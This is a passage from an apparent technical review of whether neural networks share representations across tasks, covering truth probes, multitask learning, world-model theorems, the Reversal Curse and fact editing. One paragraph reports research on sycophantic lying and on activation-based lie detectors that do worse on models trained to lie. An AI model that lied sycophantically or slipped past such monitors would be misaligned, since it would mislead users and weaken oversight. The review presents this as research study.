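Even in the later layers, where negation is no longer a problem, some transfers fail. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks in three families, and each task in a family needs more steps than the one before:

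| Family | What the statements require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | One fact, a negated fact, or two facts joined by "and" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." |
| Counting | Counting among two, five or six cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." |
| Arithmetic | One, two or three operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." |

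At layer 25, probes fitted on one fact worked on the other two recall tasks and on lists of two cities, where the model can compare the cities without really counting. They did much worse on longer lists. A probe fitted on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one fitted on lists of five reached 0.82. The layer therefore contained information that the two-city probe largely missed.

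The arithmetic failures are less informative. Probes trained on equations with one operation worked poorly on equations with two and worse on those with three, but true and false equations with two or three operations were hard to separate to begin with. If a model hasn't computed whether an equation is correct, it has no representation of the equation's truth that could be shared across tasks. But a probe trained on single operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the recall tasks, so arithmetic and factual recall can share a truth direction.

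Transfer also depended on the instructions in the prompt. Without an instruction, probes for two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to the recall tasks. When the prompt included an instruction to judge the statement, such as "Is the following correct?", the average AUROC rose to 0.96. A model may represent truth more generally when it is instructed to judge whether a statement is true. All four models in the study had fewer than 10 billion weights. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the differences.

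### What perpendicular probes do and don't show

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on each kind transferred well to the others, but failed on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Their AUROC there was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, including sycophantic lying.

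Ying and colleagues also explain why ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading. Activations vary a lot in some dimensions and hardly at all in most others, and a probe's weights in the dimensions that hardly vary barely affect its results. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is 0.1, which makes them look almost unrelated. But if the activations vary only in the first dimension, the two probes rank every statement identically.

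They therefore weight each dimension by how much the data vary:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is accurate on a task, another that gives nearly the same scores must be accurate too. The result still shows why nearly perpendicular weights are weak evidence for separate representations.

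Ying and colleagues showed more directly that two perpendicular probes can both be general. They fitted a probe on all the data, deleted its direction, fitted another on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each classified truth well across all the domains. After deleting the more general directions, they also found directions that worked for one domain and were near chance on the rest.

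Failed transfer is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a model uses one truth variable for every task, and correct answers in a biology dataset contain more common words. A probe trained on that dataset may rely mostly on word frequency, and will then fail on arithmetic even though both tasks use the same truth variable. Azizian's results are compatible with both this explanation and separate representations for each task.

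Training can also make a model's representations of two kinds of truth less alike. Probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which has had further training. This drop is a practical problem for monitoring, whatever the explanation. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that lie detectors based on activations did much worse on models specially trained to lie than on models prompted to lie.

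### Does the model use the same direction?

An intervention could distinguish between the explanations that are consistent with the probe results. A researcher would fit a direction on one task, edit the network's activity along it during a second task with a different kind of answer, and compare the effect with that of editing along a direction fitted on the second task.

| Explanation | Edit along the other task's direction | Edit along the task's own direction |
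|---|---|---|
| Both tasks read one truth variable | Changes the answer as predicted | Changes the answer as predicted |
| Each task reads its own variable | Little or no effect | Changes the answer as predicted |
| The probes found cues the model doesn't use | Little or no effect | Little or no effect |

To rule out a direction that combines two separate codes, like the averaged country direction, the researcher would also need to remove whatever the two directions share and repeat the edit.

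*MetaOthello* (2026) includes a test of this kind for Othello and its variants. In one pairing of ordinary Othello with a variant, the directions representing pieces in the two games were only moderately similar, but those from ordinary Othello worked about as well as the variant's own for editing the model's representation of the variant's board.

Marks and Tegmark came close to such a test for truth. They fitted directions on one topic and used them to change how Llama 2 labelled statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE. Each direction is a difference between average activations. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

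| Data used to fit the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 70B model, a direction fitted on numbers strongly changed the answers about Spanish. This is good evidence for something shared across topics, but it may be the probability of the text rather than its truth. The direction for likely text also had large effects, and truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in these statements about Spanish words. Repeating the edit on the negated statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would help to distinguish the two.

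The answer also took the same form every time, so this test can't distinguish a direction that simply pushes the model towards saying TRUE from a variable that the model also uses in other tasks. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) has the same limitation. Steering along truth directions switched nearly all the True and False answers in every tested model except Qwen.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether one statement affects the model's assessment of another. Moving a premise's representation along a truth direction in Llama 2 13B changed the probe's score for a related hypothesis. This suggests that later computation uses the premise's truth value, but the experiment measured the effect with the same direction and didn't test a different kind of answer.

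Ying and colleagues added directions fitted on other data to Llama 3.1 8B and measured how strongly it preferred the correct answer to an open factual question over a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Most specialised directions increased the preference, by 0.05 on average on a logarithmic scale, or about 5% in the ratio of the two probabilities. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction may only be a combination of specialised ones, with no role of its own in the model. But they also point out that it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, and that the sycophancy direction reduced the preference even more. The effects are too small to settle whether the general direction has its own role.

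A failed edit isn't conclusive either. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the truth perfectly, but small edits along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on the model's answers. The model already gave no truthful answers on the relevant trials, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

Nobody appears to have run the full comparison on tasks as different as recalling facts, counting cities and solving maths problems. Azizian's tasks would also need an extra step at the end, because the probes are applied to the model's state after it has finished answering. A researcher could then ask the model whether to revise its answer, and check whether a truth direction fitted on statements about cities changes that decision for a maths problem.

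## Does training on several tasks produce shared representations?

Training on several tasks makes shared representations more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The network has to keep the information its tasks need, but it can store that information in a separate form for each task.

### Several outputs on one hidden layer

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small networks in which a single hidden layer feeds several outputs, one for each task. The errors at all the outputs adjust the weights leading into that layer, so a feature that develops for one task is available to the others. But a hidden unit's connections to some outputs can stay weak, so some units may serve only one task.

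In one of Caruana's experiments, a network predicted which way to steer from a 32-pixel strip of a simulated road. When it was also trained to predict eight other properties of the road, such as the positions of its edges, its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on the same images for steering alone. To test whether the content of the extra tasks mattered, Caruana shuffled their answers among the images, and the benefit disappeared.

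Training on several tasks can produce shared representations through what Caruana calls eavesdropping. Suppose two tasks, T and U, both need a feature F, which is easy to learn from T and hard to learn from U. A network trained only on U may never learn F, but a network trained on both can learn F through T and then use it for U.

Caruana also measured how much of the hidden layer different tasks shared. One network with 64 hidden units learned 120 functions of six numbers, A to F, such as "if A is more than ½, give B, otherwise give C". Functions that shared more variables tended to rely on the same units, while those that shared none tended slightly to rely on different ones. The network wasn't told which functions were related, so it must have learned this from the training examples. As with the circuits in language models, however, shared units don't establish that two functions use the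 same variable.

Training a network on two tasks together can even push their representations apart. Caruana built two tasks, T and U, so that a network could learn T through solution A or B, and U through solution A or C. When training on each task favored neither of its solutions, a network trained on both usually settled on A for both. But when training on T strongly favored B, the network usually settled on C for U, although a network trained on U alone was equally likely to reach A or C. Training on T had moved the hidden layer away from A, which made A harder to reach for U.

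### What the tasks force a network to keep

A little algebra shows why more tasks should help. Suppose that everything relevant about an input fits in a list of d numbers, z. For a cardboard box, z could be the width, height and depth, so d = 3. The network turns z into a hidden state h = Az, and its tasks require the outputs Wz, where each row of W is one task. If the network computes its outputs from h with a matrix B, then getting every answer exactly right means that

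BAz = Wz for every z, so BA = W

Two boxes that produce the same h also produce the same outputs. The matrix A can therefore discard a difference between boxes only if no task depends on it. With d independent tasks, meaning that none is a combination of the others, every difference matters to at least one task, so h has to keep all of z. Some matrix A⁺ then recovers z from h, and for any new linear task v·z,

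v·z = (vᵀA⁺)h

The network can learn the new task by training a new readout from h, with no change to A.

With only two tasks, something can get lost. Suppose that one task asks for width plus height and the other asks for depth. The hidden state then needs only two numbers:

h = (z₁ + z₂, z₃)

A 2 × 1 × 5 box and a 1 × 2 × 5 box both give (3, 5). A new readout could add the two numbers to get the sum of all three dimensions, which is 8 for both boxes. But no readout could compute width minus height, which is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. A larger hidden state might happen to keep this difference, but the two tasks don't require it. If we add width minus height as a third task, the network has to keep it.

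This argument is about which information survives, and information can survive without being shared. For the three tasks, the network could use

h = (z₁ + z₂, z₃, z₁ − z₂)

and copy each number to one output. A probe could easily recover the width, which is half of (z₁ + z₂) + (z₁ − z₂). Yet editing any one of the numbers in h changes only one answer, so each number is tied to its own output.

Sharing is unavoidable if there are more tasks than dimensions in h. Suppose we add a fourth task, the sum of all three dimensions, but keep h at three numbers. The answers to the original three tasks determine h, so no edit to h can change the fourth answer without changing at least one of the others. If h had four numbers, the network could again use a separate number for each task.

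Language models can do far more tasks than their residual streams have dimensions, but they don't necessarily share representations across those tasks. Unlike the box network, which gives all its answers at once, a language model can answer one question at a time and use the same dimensions for different content in each task, as the attention heads that Mohapatra and Bassett studied do.

### Abstract codes

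The algebra doesn't directly cover yes-or-no tasks, because each answer contains much less information than a number. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) found by experiment that about the same number of yes-or-no tasks is enough. They were interested in how brains might form representations that generalise.

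Johnston and Fusi give the example of berries that vary in colour and shape. Suppose someone learns to separate red from blue berries using only round ones. In what Johnston and Fusi call an abstract representation, the same rule also works for other shapes, because colour lies along the same direction whatever the shape. If each neuron instead responded only to a particular combination, such as red and round, the rule would fail on a new shape.

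They described each stimulus with five numbers, then used one network to scramble these numbers across nearly 200 dimensions, with only about 4% of its units active for any one stimulus. A second network received this scrambled input and learned a set of random yes-or-no tasks. Each task was to determine which side of a flat boundary a stimulus was on in the space of the five original numbers.

Johnston and Fusi tested whether the layer before the outputs was abstract by training a linear classifier on a new task with stimuli from only one half of the space, then testing it on the other half. A stricter test used linear regression to recover one of the original numbers. Accuracy on the scrambled input dropped sharply in the untrained half.

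After training on a single task, the second network's representation collapsed onto one dimension, which held the answer to that task. With two tasks, it was mostly two-dimensional. Once there were at least as many tasks as original numbers, the representation became fully abstract. Similar representations appeared when the network was trained by reinforcement learning, and when only a fraction of the tasks were closely related to the original numbers.

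This is stronger evidence than a normal probe result, since a rule learned in one region also has to work in another. But the setup makes this outcome more likely, because all the tasks read the same layer, and a flat boundary is easiest to read from a layer that arranges stimuli as the original numbers do. The tests also show what a new task could use, but not which existing tasks depend on the representation, since they don't change it and measure the effect.

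*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that the range of the tasks matters more than their number. It presents a theorem and concludes from it that networks can converge on the same representation as long as their tasks together span the space of the underlying data. In the box example, even a hundred tasks would not force a network to keep width minus height if they depended only on width plus height and on depth.

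### Reused dynamics

Some tasks unfold over time, so a network must keep or change information as it goes. Neuroscientists model such tasks with recurrent networks, which repeatedly update an internal state. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) studied networks trained on many such tasks and found that they reuse "dynamical motifs", patterns in how the state changes over time, across tasks.

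The usual set has 15 tasks. As *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes it, the network receives a signal that identifies the task, four noisy sensory inputs and a signal that tells it when to hold still. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* uses four tasks of the same type, all based on an angle:

| | Report the same angle | Report the opposite angle |
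|---|---|---|
| The angle stays visible | DelayPro | DelayAnti |
| The angle disappears before the response | MemoryPro | MemoryAnti |

Both memory tasks require the network to hold an angle after it has disappeared. A network could learn one way of keeping an angle stable and use it in both tasks, then apply a different final step in MemoryAnti. Driscoll and colleagues report this kind of reuse.

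A common motif is closer to a common operation than to a common variable. Similarly, some attention heads in GPT-2 Medium copy names in one task and colours in another. To show that the network uses the same stored angle in both memory tasks, a researcher would have to replace that angle and check that the network reports the new angle in one task and its opposite in the other. The 15 tasks also all use the same three output channels, so they are a weaker test of sharing than tasks with very different kinds of answer.

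Brains also seem to reuse representations across tasks. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. They found that the same subspaces of neural activity represented relevant information in several tasks, and that each task engaged these subspaces differently.

### One set of cities, seven tasks

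Park's experiment with cities gives a cleaner test of what additional tasks do in a transformer, because every task depends on the same hidden facts. Each city has a random number for a name, so the name contains no information about where it is. The transformer never sees a coordinate. It sees only lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" and learns to predict them one character at a time. The seven tasks ask for:

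- the distance between two cities
- the area of a triangle of cities
- the angle that three cities form
- the compass direction from one city to another
- whether a city lies inside the shape that other cities outline
- the perimeter of a shape
- whether two line segments cross

Park first trained a separate six-layer model on each task. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates well from the representations of every model except the one trained on crossing. But the layouts looked very different when Park plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass task separate clusters, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. The probe would have missed these differences because it picks out only the directions that carry coordinates.

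The layouts' CKA similarity varied considerably, even between models trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The distance models differed most from the others.

Park then trained models on two or three tasks at a time and compared pairs of models that had no task in common. For example, one model might have learned distances and triangle areas, and the other compass directions and perimeters. Average CKA was substantially higher than for single-task models and levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. The starting weights also mattered less. In a model trained on all seven tasks, a plot of the activations looked like a world map, even without a probe to find the coordinates.

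Single-task models were also accurate on their own tasks, so better performance doesn't explain why the multi-task models became more similar. Neither does longer training, because every model was trained on 42 million lines, counting repeats. However, each task had its own million lines, so a two-task model had twice as many different lines as a single-task model and repeated each one half as often. Park attributes the convergence to task diversity, but training a single-task model on two million different lines would be a useful control.

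In Park's experiments, models failed to learn the crossing task on its own but learned it when it was paired with any other task. This looks like Caruana's eavesdropping. Park speculates that the companion task leads the model to develop coordinates, which it can then use for the crossing task. If so, the two tasks share a representation, but the companion task might also help by making training easier in some other way. Removing or editing the coordinates while the model answers a crossing question would help decide between these explanations.

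A CKA of 0.85 between two models does not show whether the tasks within either model share representations. Evidence from inside a single model is more limited. Park reports that the task named at the start of a line had a negligible effect on the representation of a city. This is consistent with a single city representation used for every task, but also with several representations that the model always computes, whatever the task. When Park later trained the seven-task model on new cities, what it learned from some tasks did not carry over to the others.

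### Does a longer list of tasks leave fewer solutions?

Park presents the convergence as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks should have more similar representations. Their broader hypothesis is that the representations of different networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality.

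In one comparison of 78 image models, those that could solve more of a standard set of tasks also had representations more similar to one another. Better language models were also more similar to image models. Narrow training seemed to have the opposite effect. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learns by matching images to text, was less similar to language models after further training on image classification.

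Huh and colleagues measured similarity as the share of an item's nearest neighbours that two models had in common. For images and their captions, this score rose to only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or about one in six neighbours. They leave open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a major difference that needs an explanation.

Adding tasks can only shrink the set of solutions, because any network that can do tasks 1 to 10 can also do tasks 1 to 5. But the smaller set may still contain very different networks. If we add the continent as a third task in the country example, the hub network needs one more step that reads the country vector, and the two-path network can gain a third path. A network with a separate path for each task remains a possible solution however many tasks we add, if it has enough capacity.

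Something else must therefore favour the hub. Huh and colleagues suggest that training tends to find simple solutions, especially in larger networks. A hub is simpler in that it works out the country only once. But larger networks also have more room for separate paths, so how much sharing we should expect depends on how strongly training favours simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. A system that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane, and narrow systems may benefit from shortcuts that ignore much of reality, especially when energy or computing power is scarce. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* argues instead that limits on energy could help networks converge by removing activity their tasks don't need, provided the tasks cover the underlying data.

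### What a general agent must know about its environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture and training. This model gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken.

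The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must be able to see which state it is in. The probabilities must stay the same over time, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. Its behaviour is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. The theorem also requires a minimum level of success:

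chance that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × highest chance possible

This has to hold for goals with up to n steps. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate that we can recover from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose that P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, so δ = 0.5 and n = 101. The error is then at most 0.1. Agents that can achieve longer goals, or achieve them more reliably, must have more accurate models. But an agent may know almost nothing about how rare a rare event is. If P were 0.001, the limit on the error would be about 0.006, six times the true probability.

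The proof relies on the agent's choices. Imagine a robot that will push a stiff door 100 times. With its first move, it must predict whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times, and it succeeds if the prediction is correct. A competent robot chooses the likelier outcome. If its choice switches when k is about 70, we can infer that the door opens on about 70% of pushes, even though the robot never had to report that number.

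Richens and colleagues also tested this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agents did reasonably well on average at long goals.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. Having to pursue goals with several steps forces an agent to learn them.

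The theorem doesn't show that the model is stored in one place, because the method uses only the agent's choices. Suppose an agent were a table with a separate entry for every history and goal. If the entries were good enough, the theorem would apply, and we could recover the 70% by comparing the robot's entries for different values of k. But no single entry would contain that number, and changing one entry would leave the others unchanged. A network with one model of the door, used for every goal, could make the same choices. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it in a particular way, such as for planning.

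A real network is far too small to store such a table, so some reuse is likely, but this follows from limited capacity rather than from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which excludes many realistic situations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

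### The same skull from two networks

Kumar and colleagues compared two trained networks that draw the same skull but have very different internals, so this combination is not limited to imaginary tables. The skull is nearly symmetrical, so a network needs to work out most of the skull's features only once. It could convert each pixel's horizontal position into a distance from the centre line and use that distance to draw both sides. This is the hub arrangement, with distance from the centre as the common variable.

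In the network from Picbreeder, where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers and persist in later ones. Separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. A network with the same architecture, trained with gradient descent from random weights, shows symmetry only at the output and none in its hidden layers.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. Most changes kept the skull recognisable. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always broke the symmetry and distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call this representation fractured because the two sides of the picture have separate mechanisms, and entangled because those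 mechanisms interfere with each other.

Kumar and colleagues still found the difference between the networks when they looked at combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because a network can store an orderly feature along a direction that involves many neurons, so the disorder might appear only when looking at single neurons. The difference also appeared with two other Picbreeder images and with a more common type of neuron.

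It is much less clear that large models have the same problem. Each trained network learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture stands for everything a network can do, since each pixel is a separate input with its own required output. But the training never required the network to use symmetry for a second purpose, so the experiment doesn't test whether more tasks would have produced a more orderly network. Park's results suggest that they might. A direct test would be to train one network to draw many symmetrical pictures and check whether symmetry appears in its early layers.

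The comparison is also between a typical product of gradient descent and an unusual product of evolution. Picbreeder users chose the skull from a vast number of possible images, after a long series of earlier pictures that people had also chosen to develop. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this process favours networks that change in orderly ways. They call the setting a toy and don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured representations.

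Their evidence from language models includes a test of GPT-3, a model from 2020. In three attempts at each sum, it always added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers correctly but always gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 used different mechanisms for the two sums. It may have, but a single addition mechanism could also give both answers if the animal words distorted the numbers it received. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to replace the model's internal representation of one number and check whether the same replacement changes both sums as expected.

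## When a network learns something in one task, do its other tasks use it?

When a network learns a single new fact by fine-tuning, it often doesn't use that fact in other tasks. Broad changes in how a model behaves seem to carry over to other tasks much more, and researchers have traced some of these changes to features that affect many kinds of answer.

Transfer between tasks is the hardest test of sharing, because a network can use a shared representation when it runs and still bypass it when it learns. The shortcut from "the Hexagon" straight to "Paris" is an example.

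A small calculation shows how much such a shortcut can matter when the hub network learns a nickname only from questions about capitals. Let z be the value that the nickname gives to the shared country variable, and let s be the strength of the shortcut. Both start at 0. The output for the capital is

y = az + bs

where a and b are fixed and the right answer is y = 1. Gradient descent changes z in proportion to a and s in proportion to b, so it stops at

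z = a / (a² + b²) and s = b / (a² + b²)

Without the shortcut, z would have to reach 1/a. With the shortcut, the network answers the capital question perfectly even though z gets only a fraction a² / (a² + b²) of the way there. If a is 3 and b is 1, that fraction is 90%, and the language task, which reads z, receives nearly the right value. If a is 1 and b is 3, the fraction is 10%, and the language task learns almost nothing.

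### A hundred cities in the Atlantic

Park tested this kind of learning by teaching invented cities to the transformer that had learned all seven geometric tasks. The 100 cities, called Atlantis, lie in the middle of the Atlantic Ocean. Adding them doesn't change any of the correct answers about existing cities.

In each run, Park fine-tuned the network on 100,000 lines from one task, every one of which mentioned at least one Atlantis city. The data also included 20,000 lines from the original training, to prevent forgetting, and 256 lines per task without Atlantis, to keep all seven tasks active. Park then asked about Atlantis in every task. For tasks with numerical answers, the score was

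improvement = log(E₀ / E) / log(E₀ / E_old)

where E₀ is the error on Atlantis before fine-tuning, E is the error afterwards and E_old is the network's usual error on the old cities. A score of 0 means that nothing improved, and 1 means that the network handles Atlantis as well as any other place. If the error fell from 1,000 to 100 and the usual error was 10, the score would be 0.5.

By this score, all the other tasks used what the network learned through angles, but none used what it learned through distances. The amount of transfer between two tasks also correlated with how similar their representations were in separate networks, each trained on only one of the tasks. This is odd because the network in this experiment had learned all seven tasks together. If it had one map of the world, it is hard to see why transfer would be related to the representations in single-task networks.

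Park then fine-tuned on two tasks at once, in all 21 combinations. The natural expectation is that the better of the two teachers decides the result, which Park calls the best-teacher model:

improvement on task i from j and k together = the larger of (improvement from j alone, improvement from k alone)

Many pairs roughly met this expectation, but pairs that included distance fell below it. Adding correct distance data to the data from one task made the network worse at using Atlantis in others. The calculation with z and s can't explain this, because a second task that reads the same variable could only bring z closer to its right value or leave it where it was. Something about learning distances must also interfere with what the network learns from the other task.

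The activations show a matching difference. Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from 4,000 of the old cities and applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it did not. In one network fine-tuned with distances, Atlantis lay visibly off the surface containing the other cities. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed those cities as accurately as any others, so the ocean location does not explain the errors.

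Park hypothesizes that learning from distances stores new cities in "hidden spaces", directions that the other tasks don't use. A simpler possibility is that the original network already had a separate code for distances, which neither the probe nor a plot of the activations revealed. The forward pass would then never have been fully shared, which would explain why the learning didn't spread to other tasks. Editing an old city's position on the common map and checking whether the network's distance outputs for that city change would help distinguish these explanations.

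Because the evidence is correlational, Park doesn't claim that making the tasks' representations more alike would improve the spread. Distance is the only task of the seven that behaves this way. The network is tiny, with six layers and 128 dimensions, and so is the version twice as wide that showed the same pattern.

### Facts that work in one direction

Language models fail in a similar way on a task that looks much easier. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first, across 30 wordings of each fact. A third set appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

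| Order in the training data | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models had partly learned the reverse without making the right name probable enough to be output. They compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data and found no detectable difference. Larger models, other training settings and more data didn't help.

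The same asymmetry appears for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it identified the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. This is weaker evidence than the invented facts because GPT-4's training data isn't public. Safety training might also have made GPT-4 less likely to discuss private individuals, but Llama 1 models without such training showed the same gap.

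The two directions can share their representations of both people and still fail to share the fact that connects them. Suppose that perpendicular vectors a and b, each of length 1, stand for Daphne Barrington and her film, and that the network stores the link between them in a matrix

W = baᵀ

Then Wa = b, so the name leads to the film. But Wb = 0, so the film leads nowhere. The transposed matrix would take b back to a, and in that sense the information is there, but the network never multiplies by the transposed matrix. Training on "A is B" only ever rewards predicting B after A. (Real networks don't store facts this neatly, though some research suggests that MLP blocks can work as a lookup memory.)

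*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. To address this, they train on each text a second time in reverse, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This helps a good deal, but it works by supplying the missing direction, so the network doesn't have to infer it.

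Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, repeated the tests with newer models, including Gemma 3 4B. Models given ordinary next-token training still scored close to 0% on reversed questions. The simplest dataset had 20 relations among 1,000 items, which made 40,000 possible sentences counting both directions. The researchers trained a small transformer on all but 200 of them. Although it saw thousands of facts stated in both directions, it couldn't infer the 200 missing sentences from their reversed versions.

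They compared this with two methods that hide words and make the model fill them in. One trains a model that, like BERT, can use the words both before and after a blank. The other gives an ordinary left-to-right model a copy of the sentence with words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence.

| Facts | BERT-style model | Left-to-right model with blanked copies | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
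| Simple relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last column, anything could be hidden except the item that the reversed question asks for, and the models failed completely. So the successful models seem to have learned to predict A from B as a separate task, rather than inferring it from the fact that A is B.

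The internal states fit this reading. In both kinds of model, the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse. In the left-to-right model, a linear classifier couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models behave as though they store two entries. However, they measured activity just before the model answered, and the two questions have different answers, so we should expect some distance between the states even if both answers come from one stored fact. Changing the fact in one direction and checking whether the other direction changes too would give better evidence.

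Large current models are harder to test. Asking one about Tom Cruise's mother gives little evidence, because the example is now famous and the reverse direction is probably in the training data. Models that write out their reasoning could also get the right answer without any change in how they store the fact. Such a model could list film stars, recall each one's mother in the direction it knows, and notice which name matches.

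### Facts that a model can recite but not use

A network that can recall a fact when continuing a text may fail to recall it when answering a question, even if the question asks for the fact in the same direction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six sentences giving details such as the person's birthday, university and employer. They trained a small language model on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half.

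When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text but could barely answer any questions about the other half. Bigger models, longer training and different ways of fine-tuning made no difference. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data contained several versions of each biography, with different wording or sentence order.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where the model stores the facts. When it was trained on varied biographies of each person, a nearly linear probe could read the person's details from the activity at the name itself. When it was trained on a single biography of each person, the information was spread over the other words in the text. A plausible explanation is that in a single biography the employer always follows the same birthday, home town, university and subject, so the model can use that whole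 combination as its cue. If the sentences come in a different order each time, the name is the only cue that reliably comes first.

The two arrangements correspond closely to a shared representation and an output-tied one. The model can use the employer for both reciting and answering if it is available at the name, but only for reciting if it is available only after four particular sentences. The evidence comes from probes and differences between training sets, so it doesn't directly show that the answers depend on the activity at the name. But correct answers always occurred together with the employer being available at the name, and a question that contains only the name gives the model little else to use.

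When Allen-Zhu and Li included several biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, in a model's training data, the model also became much better at answering questions about people with only one biography. The celebrities' biographies didn't contain the other people's facts, so the model must have learned a way of storing facts that it applied to everyone.

The timing of the question-and-answer training also matters. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even with only one biography per person. With more natural biographies written by another language model, it answered 77.7% correctly. The same question-and-answer data barely helped when they came after the model had already stored the facts in a form that was hard to use for answering questions.

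Training a model to fill in blanks doesn't always solve this problem. BERT-type models, which did well on reversal, couldn't extract most of these facts, however varied the biographies were. They succeeded only when the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as the parts of a date.

Models can also fail to reason with facts they can retrieve. A companion 2023 paper on knowledge manipulation reports that models that could state a person's details had trouble using them in simple classifications or comparisons unless they wrote the details down first.

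### Editing a fact and putting it in the prompt

Researchers have also tried to change facts by editing a model's weights directly. After a successful edit, the model might say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If the tower's location were one variable that many tasks used, the model should also say that the local currency before the euro was the lira and suggest the Colosseum as a nearby sight. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such "ripple effects" with thousands of edits. The methods often changed the target fact without consistently changing the facts that follow from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

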